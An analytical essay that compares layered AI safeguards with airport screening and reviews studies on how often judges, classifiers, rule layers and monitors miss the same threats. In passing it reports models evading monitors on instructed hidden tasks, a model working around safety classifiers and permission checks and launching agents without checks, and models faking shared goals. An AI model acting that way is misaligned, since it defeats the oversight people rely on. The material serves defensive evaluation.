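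A rule layer can block the command before it runs if its text matches a forbidden pattern. This check takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time. O'Shei recommends keeping such "deterministic boundary controls that the model cannot talk itself out of". But pattern matching can't distinguish a folder of old logs from one that holds the company's only backup.

A judge model can address that question because its input can include the company's instructions and the agent's earlier steps as well as the command. It also acts before the command runs, but each decision requires another language model call, which takes time and money. Finally, the system can send the action to a person for approval, who may know things that aren't in the text, such as that a colleague needs the folder tomorrow.

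Recent incidents at Anthropic illustrate why agents need more than a rule layer. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) includes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. Submitting a form is usually harmless, so a rule that blocked every submission would cause constant false alarms. A judge model or a person would have a better chance of recognising a form that shouldn't be submitted. Anthropic reports that the cases it found had minimal effect on the outside world.

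One weakness of human approval is that the reviewer may rarely see a harmful action. If she reviews 200 actions a day and one in 10,000 is harmful (both invented figures), she will see a harmful one about every 50 working days. Officers at an X-ray screen face the same problem, and she may not have had their training. Neither the system card's executive summary nor OpenAI's overview gives a miss rate for rule layers, judge models that block actions, or human approval.

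Anthropic has measured how often a model can evade a monitor that watches agents. In a test called LinuxArena, it instructed Mythos 5.1 to carry out hidden tasks. The model succeeded without the monitor noticing 22% of the time with extended reasoning off and 13.9% of the time with it on. These aren't quite miss rates, because the model could also fail at the task itself. They also apply to a model that was trying to evade detection, with prompts chosen to bring out its best performance. The monitor works offline, so it reviews actions after they happen.

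OpenAI monitors every use of Astra that involves tools, which it says has a "significant compute cost". Its overview gives neither the cost nor the monitor's error rates. Forkast reports that a monitor that read only Astra's written reasoning caught less than 11% of cases when Astra was instructed to evade it, down from nearly 100%. OpenAI notes that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions in its tests.

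The checks themselves can also break. Anthropic's internal monitoring found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, usually to finish what the user had asked for. These cases, together with a few in which it launched other agents without permission checks, made up fewer than 100 in every million monitored responses, not counting any the monitoring missed.

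Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sandboxing, blocking classifiers and human review of code changes as safeguards for the company's own agents. A sandbox is a closed environment that limits what an agent can reach. It reduces the damage from an undetected threat, as a blast-resistant luggage container does.

### Matching the airport to the AI model

Most of these safeguards have a rough counterpart at an airport, but each comparison fails somewhere.

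| Airport layer | AI layer | What they have in common | Where the match breaks down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescreening | Account checks | Both decide how strictly later layers treat someone | TSA compares every passenger's name with watchlists, while Anthropic's verification programmes examine only those who apply for looser safeguards |
| Scanners and X-ray machines | Guard classifiers and probes | Both produce a score and need a threshold | A passenger can't reword a piece of metal, but a user can reword a prompt |
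| Secondary screening | Second-stage classifier | Both examine only selected cases | A pat-down gathers new physical evidence, while the classifier reads the same exchange again |
| Random checks | Sampled human audit | Selection doesn't depend on what the other layers found | Officers search a passenger before she boards, but an auditor usually reads a conversation after the user has the answer |
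| Questioning | Review of a whole conversation | Both can reveal a story that doesn't make sense | An officer can ask a new question, while a reviewer has only what the user chose to write |

Random audits are the least developed of these AI layers in the published accounts. Anthropic samples real traffic to measure its classifiers, but a language model grades the samples. Self-assessment sends the conversations with the highest priority scores to human reviewers, which is closer to profiling than to random selection. Only a random audit would give a dangerous conversation with a low score the same chance of human review as any other.

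Trained refusal has no good counterpart at an airport, because the model is both what an attacker wants to use and one of the layers protecting it. The equivalent would be an aircraft that could refuse to take off with a bomb on board.

### Layers made from the same material

An airport's machines at least sense different things, whereas many of the layers around Claude are made from Claude.

Most of these safeguards depend on a language model, and some share the same one. The same model refuses requests, computes the activations that the probe reads, and writes the self-assessment afterwards. The second-stage classifier in Cunningham and colleagues' system comes from a smaller Claude model. Claude Opus 4.8 answers requests flagged by Fable 5.1's classifiers and also runs Anthropic's main offline monitor. Rule layers and human approval don't depend on a model unless one wrote the rules or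 summarised the action for the person approving it.

The layers also share training data. Cunningham and colleagues trained their experimental probe on about a quarter of the examples they had used for the separate classifiers. A classifier built from Claude Sonnet 4 scored those examples, and the probe learned to predict those scores from Claude Sonnet 4's activations. The probe could therefore reproduce that classifier's errors, although the researchers got similar results with the original labels.

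When Anthropic's monitoring flags harmful answers, staff can change how they train the model or adjust its system prompt, according to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*. This is a sensible way to fix known problems, but if monitoring overlooks some kind of harm, nobody will know to train the model against it, and both monitoring and training may keep missing it.

Detectors with common origins are more likely to miss the same inputs, but their origins alone don't show how often this happens. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, scores from the probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than scores from two separate classifiers, even though all three had learned from the same kind of data.

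## Do AI safeguards miss the same cases?

Two papers from 2026 count how many threats get past several AI safeguards at once. One covers checks on agents' actions, and the other covers safeguards around chatbots under attack.

### A rule layer and four judges

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Chenglin Yang tested five layers on 1,119 actions that an agent might propose. One layer was a set of rules with 174 text patterns. The other four used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus as judges. Each action was labeled "allow", "warn" or "block", and the 560 labeled "block" are the threats. Nobody adapted these threats to get past the layers, so the results don't show how the layers would do against an attacker who adapts.

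| Two layers | Miss rate of each | Joint miss rate by multiplication | Measured joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rule layer and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Multiplying the miss rates of Haiku and Opus predicts that about six of the 560 threats would get past both, but 29 did. For the rule layer and Opus, the same calculation predicts about eight, and seven got past both.

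Suppose a company already uses Opus as its judge, which misses 59 of these threats. Adding Haiku would stop 30 of the 59. Adding the rule layer would stop 52, even though the rule layer misses more threats than Haiku when each works alone.

These figures use a lenient scoring, which counts a threat as caught if a layer refers it to a person. Yang also used a strict scoring that counts referrals as misses, because the tested stack had no person in it. The choice of scoring matters most for GPT-5.5, which referred 47 of the 560 threats. Its miss rate is 1.4% if people act on every referral and 9.8% if they act on none. Switching to strict scoring reversed five conclusions, and in each case the lenient scoring had made the judge that referred the most look better.

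Under strict scoring, the miss correlation (φ) between two judges ranges from 0.33 to 0.60, with a median of 0.43. It ranges from −0.03 to 0.05 between the rule layer and a judge.

### How many layers is a stack worth?

Yang converts these results into *multiplication-equivalent layers*, the number of independent layers that would have the same joint miss rate as the real stack:

*n* = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(*g*)

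In the formula, ln is the natural logarithm and *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates (for two layers, the square root of their product). If *n* independent layers each miss a share *g* of threats, together they miss *g*ⁿ. Solving for *n* gives the formula. Haiku and Opus each miss 10.5% and together miss 5.2%, so *n* is ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105, or 1.3. For the rule layer and Opus, *g* is 11.9% and *n* is just over 2.

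The table gives the results under strict scoring.

| Stack | Threats that every layer missed (of 560) | Multiplication-equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|
| Two Claude judges | 35–53 | 1.22–1.32 |
| One Claude judge and GPT-5.5 | 27–32 | 1.34–1.44 |
| Three Claude judges | 32 | 1.46 |
| All four judges | 19 | 1.65 |
| Rule layer and one judge | 7–14 | 1.86–2.09 |
| Rule layer and all four judges | 2 | 2.77 |

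The rule layer plus any one judge missed fewer threats than all four judges together, and it needs one model call per action instead of four.

A stack can have a high *n* and still miss many threats. Two independent layers that each miss half of all threats have an *n* of exactly 2, but together they still miss a quarter. The number can also overstate the benefit of stacking layers with very different miss rates. If a rule layer misses 52.9% of threats, a judge misses 5%, and the rule layer catches nothing that the judge misses, *n* is 1.65 even though the rule layer adds no protection. Yang therefore reports the lowest possible *n* beside each result. For the two-layer stacks in the table, this minimum is between 1.01 and 1.17, so the comparison between rules and judges is still valid.

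Pairing a Claude judge with GPT-5.5 looks slightly better than pairing two Claude judges. The difference may not be real, because Yang's GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older collection that didn't record the model version. Yang also tested a judge from another company, DeepSeek, on two of the three sets of actions, and kept better records for it. Each pair that included the DeepSeek judge was worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, about the same as two Claude judges. Using a second judge from another company therefore seems to gain very little over using a second Claude judge.

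The overlap between layers was much more stable than their miss rates. In the main test, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 threats under the lenient scoring and flagged 4 of the 379 harmless actions. When Yang repeated the test with the older Sonnet 4.6, that model missed 21 threats but flagged 76 harmless actions. Two judges were still worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers under strict scoring, and the rule layer with one judge was worth 1.88 to 2.18.

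An operator might not notice that a judge has changed. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches of actions, but the older Opus 4.8 answered 50 of them. For 36 of those 50, the only sign was the model name recorded with each call.

### A better layer can add nothing

Under strict scoring, the three Claude judges together miss 32 threats. Adding GPT-5.5 reduces that to 19, while adding the rule layer instead reduces it to four, even though the rules alone miss more threats than GPT-5.5 alone (13.9% against 9.8%).

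The explanation is how each performs on the 32 threats that reach it. GPT-5.5 misses 59% of them, six times its usual rate, because they are the ones that were difficult for other judges. The rule layer misses 13%, close to its usual rate, as expected from an independent layer.

Yang then added a pack of rules for cloud services. Tested alone, the rule layer now missed 11.1% of threats instead of 13.9%, a fifth fewer. But when the layer was combined with any three judges, the new rules stopped no additional threats, because the judges already caught everything the new rules caught.

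By contrast, a crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of threats by itself, but for each set of three judges it still stopped two or three threats that the set had missed. The cloud rules are only one example, and rules written to catch the threats that the judges are known to miss would probably do better.

### Unfamiliar threats

The rule layer did well mostly on threats its developers had prepared for. It missed 6.2% of threats in the set of actions they used to tune the rules. They added more rules after a second set exposed gaps, and the layer then missed 6.1% of threats in that set. It missed 52.9% in the remaining set, which covers areas the default rules don't target, such as cloud accounts and databases.

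At that rate, even a fully independent rule layer only roughly halves the number of threats that get past a judge. That set also contains 87 threats, too few to show whether the rules and judges missed different ones.

The result was weaker on a collection of risky commands from another research team. The rule layer missed 77% of the 558 commands that all the layers judged, and the three Claude judges missed 60% to 73%. Yang scored the overlap between each pair of layers, where 0 means the other layer also misses everything the better layer misses, and 1 means the layers are independent. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. Pairs of the rule layer and a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 in the main test. The rules still overlapped less with the judges than the judges did with each other, but they were far from independent.

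The main test did not establish independence either. Before collecting the new Claude verdicts, Yang had decided to treat a judge and the rule layer as independent only if a miss by the judge changed the odds of a miss by the rule layer by no more than a factor of two. None of the four pairs met this standard after Yang corrected for testing all four. The data were thin. Only seven threats got past both the rule layer and Opus, which is consistent with a true joint miss rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 2.6%.

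All four pairs did meet a looser standard, a φ reliably below 0.30. But Yang rejected that standard as too easy because two judges that clearly missed the same threats also met it. The test found no overlap beyond chance in the threats that rules and judges missed, but a moderate overlap could still exist.

### Seven safeguards under attack

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied chatbots and used adaptive attacks, which Yang did not. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023, and repeated the work with Llama 2, another open model from that year that refuses much more readily. The safeguards were:

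- two filters that examine the text of the prompt
- a guard classifier
- two probes that read the model's activations
- a standing instruction that encourages the model to refuse
- a method that runs several altered copies of the prompt and takes a vote

They argue that people use "failing together" for three different quantities. The first is whether the same harmful requests succeed against two safeguards when the attacker adapts to each separately. The second is whether two safeguards miss the same prompt. The third is how often an attacker who targets the whole stack succeeds.

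None of these implies the others. For example, an attacker might get the same forbidden answer past two safeguards by using a different prompt for each, even though each safeguard would have stopped the prompt that got past the other.

Some requests are easier to get answered than others, whatever safeguards surround the model. As a control for the separate attacks, Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore attacked Vicuna three times without safeguards. The requests that succeeded in one run mostly succeeded in the next, with an average φ of 0.62 between runs. Overlap between two safeguards can be attributed to the safeguards only if their φ is higher than that.

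No pair of safeguards clearly shared more misses than the control, which compared two attacks on an unprotected model. Among the 15 pairs that don't include the guard classifier, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. Five pairs were above the control's 0.62, but by at most 0.026, and the three estimates behind the control differed from each other by more than that. The safeguards are not independent, but without the control, a φ of 0.6 would have looked like strong evidence of a shared weakness.

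Much of this overlap arises because some requests are harder to block than others. When Alotaibi and Ahmed controlled for how often each request succeeded against the unprotected model, the average φ among the 15 pairs fell from 0.585 to 0.171. By this measure, difficulty accounts for 71% of the association. Another statistical method gives 83%. On Llama 2, difficulty accounts for only 34%, but attacks on that model succeeded so rarely that the control for difficulty was unreliable.

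Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same 800 attack prompts through each safeguard, and most of the safeguards blocked almost none. One filter and one probe blocked none, the other filter blocked seven, the other probe blocked 30, and the guard classifier blocked 786. The φ between the two that blocked nothing is exactly 1, because the unprotected model's answer decides the outcome in both cases. We can't infer anything about their designs from this correlation except that neither worked against these attacks.

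### One classifier did most of the work

Only the guard classifier greatly reduced the success of the main attack on Vicuna, but it and several other safeguards refused harmless prompts.

| Safeguards in place | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 8% |
| Guard classifier alone | 3% | 26% |
| The other six | 57% | 82% |
| All seven | 2% | 83% |

Adding six safeguards to the guard classifier lowered the attack's success rate by less than a percentage point, which could easily be chance. It also more than tripled the false refusals.

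Testing the safeguards separately would have missed many of these false refusals. Alotaibi and Ahmed's separate tests predicted that the full stack would refuse 60 of the 100 harmless prompts. It refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused on its own. Even fully independent false refusals would have produced a rate of only 81%. The extra refusals arise because two of the safeguards change the instructions or the prompt before the model answers, so the model receives different input than it did in the separate tests. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, the full stack refused 398.

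Separate tests also made the stack look safer than it was. Without the guard classifier, 47% of requests had succeeded against every one of the six safeguards when the attacker took them on individually, but 57% succeeded against the six together. Multiplying the six success rates would have given 14%, mostly because it counts the model's own refusals six times. (The checkpoint model had the same problem when several machines relied on one pat-down.)

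The guard classifier's 3% also depended on the attack method. Another method, which tried about a thirtieth as many prompts, succeeded 19% of the time against the classifier and 22% of the time with no safeguards, so the classifier made little difference. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that the classifier still held off 81% of those attempts, but most of them would have failed anyway.

These are small, old models, and a developer's current safeguards may behave quite differently. The study also has too little data to check Yang's finding about rules. Its only safeguard that didn't use a model was a text filter, which blocked seven of 800 prompts, too few to show whether it would catch what the other safeguards miss.

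### Do models from different companies make the same mistakes?

Research suggests that judges' errors also overlap on ordinary questions, not just on agents' actions. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies pairs of sentences and asked how the sentences in each pair were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The majority answer among 100 people counted as correct. On the main set of 1,000 questions, the average φ between two models' errors was 0.39, close to Yang's figure for judges on a very different task.

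Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes, using a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × average φ)

With nine models (*k* = 9), the result is 2.2. At the same average φ, adding more models could never raise it above about 2.6. This figure applies to a majority vote, so it isn't interchangeable with Yang's *n*, which applies when any one layer can stop a case.

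All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, while fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The panel scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the average φ to 0.46.

Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

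A judge's confidence may not reveal shared mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 difficult questions and finds that the models were usually confident in the wrong answers they shared. The main comparison had only 12 such answers, too few to be sure the overlap exceeded chance. But if the pattern is real, a system that refers an action to a person only when its judges are unsure will let these cases through.

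The overlap also appears to grow as models improve. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even after controlling for company and architecture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy.

Better judges should still miss fewer threats overall. Suppose two judges go from missing 10% of threats each to missing 5%, while φ rises from 0.43 to 0.6. Their joint miss rate falls by just over a third, from 4.9% to 3.1%. If their misses were independent, it would fall by three quarters, from 1% to 0.25%.

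Goel and colleagues also found that judges give higher marks to models that resemble them. In one example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model's answers to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model's 67%, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%. A judge may therefore approve an agent's bad action for the same reason that a similar model proposed it. Yang's tests don't capture that risk, since the actions came from prepared collections and not from agents built on the judges' own models.

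### Failure modes shared by training techniques

Dung and Mai looked for shared weaknesses by reasoning about seven techniques for making models safe, most of which work through training. They considered seven *failure modes*, conditions under which a technique might not provide safety. In one, a model learns early on to pretend that it shares its developers' goals. In another, good behaviour in training generalises in dangerous ways to new situations.

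The three techniques that best fit current practice share most of their weaknesses. These are training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and weak-to-strong training, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. Dung and Mai judge that AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are vulnerable to the same six failure modes, and human feedback to five of them. On this analysis, adding weak-to-strong training to AI feedback protects against no additional failure modes, much as Yang's cloud rules stopped no additional threats.

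Combining less similar techniques looks more promising. In *debate*, two AIs argue opposite sides in front of a human judge, while *representation engineering* changes a model's internal activations directly. At least one of these two avoids each failure mode on the list except dangerous generalisation. Of the seven techniques, only Scientist AI, a proposed kind of system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals, avoids that one. Dung and Mai expect it to be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, so companies would have a strong incentive not to use it.

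Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and its verdicts are judgements, not measurements. Two techniques that can fail under the same condition won't necessarily fail on the same occasion, so φ can't be calculated from a shared failure mode. Shared failure modes could still explain why judges from competing companies might miss similar cases, since most of those companies use similar kinds of training.

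### Shared training or shared difficulty?

If judges miss the same threats because of how companies train them, a judge trained differently should catch some of those threats. If the threats are hard for any layer to detect, changing the training will help much less.

Two models from the same company are only modestly more likely to make the same errors than two from different companies. On the larger leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that two models chose the same wrong answer about seven percentage points more often if they came from the same company, and about eight points more often if they shared an architecture. Kohli found an average φ of about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. In each of the three most similar pairs, the two models came from different companies.

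That doesn't rule out shared training, because the companies may train their models in much the same way. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models when they forecast the answers to 568 questions. It suggests overlapping internet text, similar training on human feedback and similar architectures as reasons. Forecasting exaggerates the overlap, though. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster will have given it a low probability, so their errors will be similar even if they have nothing else in common.

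Two models choosing the same wrong answer is better evidence of shared training than both simply getting the question wrong. A hard question explains why both fail, but it doesn't explain why they pick the same wrong option unless that option is especially tempting. Researchers can't apply this test to judges that only approve or block, because such a judge can be wrong about a threat only by approving it.

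Several studies have tried to measure the role of difficulty directly, with very different results.

| Study | How it measured difficulty | Share that difficulty explained |
|---|---|---|
| Alotaibi and Ahmed, Vicuna | How often attacks on the unprotected model succeeded | 71% or 83% of the correlation |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed, Llama 2 | The same | 34% of the correlation |
| Yang, pairs of judges | How many of the other layers missed the threat | 32–62% of the extra joint misses |
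| Kohli, nine judges | How much people disagreed about the answer | 7–34% of the accuracy lost to overlap |

The studies disagree partly because they define difficulty differently. Kohli measures it by what is hard for people, whereas the other two measure it by what is hard for models or what models easily comply with. If every company's training leaves models bad at recognising some kind of threat, that threat will look difficult by the model-based measures even if a person would spot it at once. Those measures therefore count some of the effect of shared training as difficulty.

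Kohli's results suggest that models share something that people don't. Even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.7 votes. Simulated panels of ten people were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. But that comparison favours people, because the correct answer was defined as the one most people gave.

Errors in the answer key can also create overlap. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that small models err in the same direction on the same estimation questions, and notes that the cause could be similar training text, the questions themselves or a faulty key. If a harmless action is labelled "block" by mistake, every good layer will appear to miss it. But such errors could explain the 5.2% joint miss rate of Haiku and Opus on their own only if they affected nearly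 5% of Yang's threats.

The rule layer allows a more direct test because it shares no training with the judges. If the threats the judges miss were hard for any detector to catch, the rules should also miss them unusually often. In the main test they didn't, which suggests those threats are hard specifically for language models. But the test wasn't entirely fair, because the people who wrote the rules had already seen many of the threats.

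On the other team's risky commands, which the authors hadn't used to tune the rules, the rule layer's misses did overlap with the judges'. After Yang adjusted for difficulty, two of the three rule-judge pairs showed no detectable overlap, but the judges' misses still overlapped with each other. Some threats are probably hard for both rules and models, and the judges probably also share some misses that Yang's measure of difficulty doesn't explain.

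## How can a whole stack be tested when attackers adapt and retry?

A joint miss rate describes a single attempt. An attacker who fails can change methods and try again, so a stack that stops 999 in 1,000 attempts may not stop someone who makes 1,000 of them.

### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose each attempt gets past the whole stack with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so:

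chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

In the table, each layer misses 10% of attempts independently.

| Layers | *q* | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Adding one of these layers gives about the same protection as cutting the number of attempts to a tenth, but limiting attempts may be much easier than building another independent layer.

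Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose one method in 1,000 always works and the others never do. Somebody who picks one method at random and repeats it 1,000 times has only a 0.1% chance of succeeding. Picking a method at random each time raises the chance to 63%, and whoever finds the working method can then use it every time and share it. The number of attempts hardly matters once somebody has a universal jailbreak, which *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines as a method that turns any question into a prompt that the model answers as though it had no safeguards.

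### Arrests and bans

An airport attacker gets few attempts, perhaps only one, because a failed attempt can end in arrest. The limit matters because, as Roth (2015) told Congress in *TSA*, a terrorist has to succeed only once, while the agency must not miss a single genuine threat.

If each failed attempt puts an attacker out of action with probability *b*, and nothing else limits the attempts, the chance of ever succeeding is:

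*q* ÷ (*q* + (1 − *q*)*b*)

When *b* is 100%, this equals *q*, so the option of retrying is worth nothing. When *b* is zero, the attacker succeeds eventually.

A chatbot user whose prompt is blocked may lose only a few seconds, so *b* depends mainly on whether the developer bans the account. With *q* at 0.1%, a 1% chance of a ban after each failure cuts the attacker's chance of success to 9.1%, and a 10% chance cuts it to 1%. But an attacker who can open ten accounts has a 61% chance of success at the 1% ban rate. Clymer and colleagues therefore pair bans with identity checks, which make it harder for a banned user to return.

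Banning users after one flag would punish too many innocent people. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless prompts, about the rate Anthropic measured on real traffic, a harmless user who sends 1,000 prompts has a 39% chance of at least one flag. The chance of three or more is only 1.4%, assuming the false alarms are independent. If every failed attempt raises a flag, an attacker would get three attempts under a three-flag rule, and so a 0.3% chance of success. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer similarly waits for repeated suspicious requests, suspends the account temporarily, and bans the user only if the requests continue after a warning.

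Rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time, matter most when people or software review conversations later. The table shows an attacker's chance of succeeding before a review ends the attempts, again with *q* at 0.1%.

| Attempts allowed | Review after 1 hour | Review after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10 an hour | 1.0% | 21% |
| 100 an hour | 9.5% | 91% |

Without review, a rate limit only delays the attacker. At ten attempts an hour, the chance of success passes 50% after about 69 hours. Review happens after the answer is given, so it protects best against plans that need many answers over weeks or months.

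### Many weak layers or one strong one?

There is a good argument against stacking weak layers to stop a capable attacker. Suppose each layer stops everyone below a certain level of skill and nobody above it. Ten layers that each stop the least skilled 90% of attackers would let the same 10% through. A single layer that stops 99% would let through only a tenth as many. Extra layers also cost money, raise false alarms, and make the whole system harder to understand.

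Retries can weaken a stack further if attackers can defeat its layers one at a time. If the combination lock in TSA's analogy had three dials with ten digits each, a thief who could feel each dial click into place would need at most 30 tries instead of 1,000. Researchers have shown that attacks carried out in stages can defeat layered pipelines around AI models.

Different layers may take different skills to defeat. An attacker who is good at persuading a language model has no particular advantage against an identity check, so a stack of different weak layers can stop someone who would get past ten similar ones.

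Retries also give the defender more chances to detect an attacker. A weak layer that flags only 10% of attempts has an 88% chance of flagging at least one of 20, if its flags are independent. It can therefore catch most attackers who try 20 times, provided someone acts on the first flag. This works only if the attacker needs many attempts, so the stack still needs something strong enough to make the early ones fail.

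It is also hard to know in advance which layer will be strongest. In the seven-safeguard study, one classifier provided nearly all the protection against the main attack but much less against another. I think it is right to spend most of the effort on one strong layer when attackers are capable, but wrong to rely on that layer alone.

### What undercover testers found

Few results of covert tests at airports are public. The best-known one leaked in June 2015. *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, 2015) reported that testers from DHS's inspector general had got mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 trials. Government officials confirmed the figure to CNN, according to CBS 58's *TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*.

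Roth, the inspector general, gave more detail that November, apparently about the same tests. Auditors had tested eight airports of different sizes (the leak had suggested dozens) and got consistent results at all of them. They tested each checkpoint as a whole instead of its separate parts. Machines, procedures and people had all failed, and Roth said the auditors had "found layers of security simply missing".

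TSA had complained about such tests before. Fishel and colleagues quote John Pistole, then its head, telling Congress in 2013 that the testers were like "super terrorists" who knew exactly what the procedures were. If testers know more than any real attacker, their results exaggerate the miss rate. The objection is fair for some covert tests, but Roth testified that the 2015 auditors had no special knowledge or training.

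The inspector general tested checkpoints again in 2017. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) quotes a source familiar with the classified report who, when asked whether the failure rate was 80%, replied, "You are in the ballpark," and called this an improvement. Taken at face value, the fall from 96% to 80% is a security enhancement factor of only 1.2. Even that small gain is uncertain, because we don't know how many tests there were or whether the testers used the same mix of threats.

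The unclassified summary, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), confirms weaknesses in equipment and officers' performance but doesn't give a rate. Later publications are no more informative:

- GAO reviewed TSA's own covert-test programmes in 2019. Rahmanan notes that, according to a government audit that year, nine weaknesses found by undercover testing were still formally unresolved in September 2018.
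- DHS OIG (2022) reported covert tests of checked-baggage screening. It found problems with officers, procedures and equipment and made three recommendations, but withheld the results.
- The classified report of November 2025 contained a finding that DHS restricted to 13 people. CBS News reports that TSA's leaders were not among them, so the people responsible for fixing the problem couldn't see it.

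The most recent public figure for a checkpoint's miss rate is therefore nine years old and comes from one unnamed source.

### What those figures measure

The 2015 result estimates the checkpoint's joint miss rate for the threats the testers chose. With 70 trials, sampling error alone leaves a range of about 88% to 99%. A threat gets through only if every layer it meets misses it, so any layer that screened all the test threats must have missed at least 96% of them, counting alarms that officers wrongly cleared as misses. At such a high rate, it hardly matters whether the layers fail independently.

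The tests left out most of the stack, so they don't show that 96% of real attacks would succeed. They didn't test whether police would have discovered the plot, the bomb would have worked or passengers would have intervened. In Stewart and Mueller's model, lowering the checkpoint's detection rate from 30% to 4% raises the attacker's chance of bringing down an aircraft from 6.9% to 9.5%. The model assumes the layers are independent, so the true increase could be larger, but the attacker's chance would still be far below 96%.

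Some covert tests examine even less. In fiscal year 2015, local TSA staff ran 5,213 tests at checkpoints in 170 airports. GAO explains that the staff designed these tests to set off the machines, to see whether officers would follow procedures and resolve the alarm. Such tests can't reveal anything about threats the machines don't detect.

The results also depended on who did the testing. TSA hired a contractor to repeat the standard tests at 40 of the airports, and officers generally did worse when the contractor ran them. For most of these airports, the difference was moderate to significant. TSA concluded that its local results probably overstated how well officers performed, and began sending teams from headquarters as well to compare their results with the local ones.

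Results can look even better when officers know they are being tested. In 2015, the year of the leak, officers passed their annual proficiency tests on the first attempt nearly 95% of the time. These tests took place away from the live checkpoint and covered particular skills, such as searching a bag or performing a pat-down. An officer who performs each step correctly in a test can still miss a threat during ordinary screening.

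### Attacks that nobody attempts

Covert tests also don't measure *deterrence*, the effect of discouraging people from trying at all. Suppose 100 people consider an attack, and the risk of arrest at a checkpoint deters 90 of them. If the checkpoint misses 80% of the other ten, eight get through. The checkpoint has prevented 92 attacks, 90 through deterrence and two through detection.

James Jay Carafano, a security expert quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Airport tests reveal major security flaws*, argued that the main purpose of screening was always to keep amateurs away and deter professionals. This is plausible, but people could use it to excuse almost any test result. Checking the claim requires an estimate of how many people would have attempted an attack without screening.

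TSA had no such estimate in 2017, but GAO suggested simulating attackers' decisions in a game. Federal guidance also allows agencies to use an indirect measure if it is closely tied to the outcome they want.

Deterrence depends on what attackers believe about the miss rate, which is a reason to keep poor results secret. But secrecy makes it harder for the public to press for improvements, and it won't deter an attacker who has another way to find out how the checkpoint performs.

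AI developers can't rely on fear of arrest as much as airports can, because many people type forbidden questions out of curiosity. Developers can still deter misuse by making it take more time than it is worth.

### Simulated threats on the X-ray screen

Threat image projection adds fictional threats to X-ray images of real bags, so airports can test X-ray officers far more often than undercover staff can visit. The officer has to spot the threat and call for a search, and the system then reveals that it was a test. TSA uses the results to monitor officers and gives more training to those who score too low.

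At one European airport, officers detected 88% of these images, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*. The 12% miss rate is far below the 96% in the 2015 covert tests, but a projected image tests only one officer at one machine. It doesn't test whether a colleague would have found the object in the bag, or whether a scanner would have found something on the passenger's body.

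The images can also be recognizable as fake. When 51 screeners rated 600 of them, they judged that about a third (after weighting) looked artificial or showed an unrealistic scene, such as a threat placed where no terrorist would put it. The share was 65% for images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for those projected onto bags. If officers had spotted every unrealistic image, their detection rate for the realistic ones would have been only about 82%. Officers might also learn to look for signs of a fake image instead of signs of a threat.

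Even a realistic test may not prepare officers for every threat. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a letter T among shapes like an L. Only 10% of ordinary pictures contained a T. The students missed fewer of the Ts in these ordinary pictures when the researchers mixed in 50 extra pictures that always had a T and revealed afterwards where it was. Unlike in Wolfe's earlier experiment, false alarms didn't rise noticeably.

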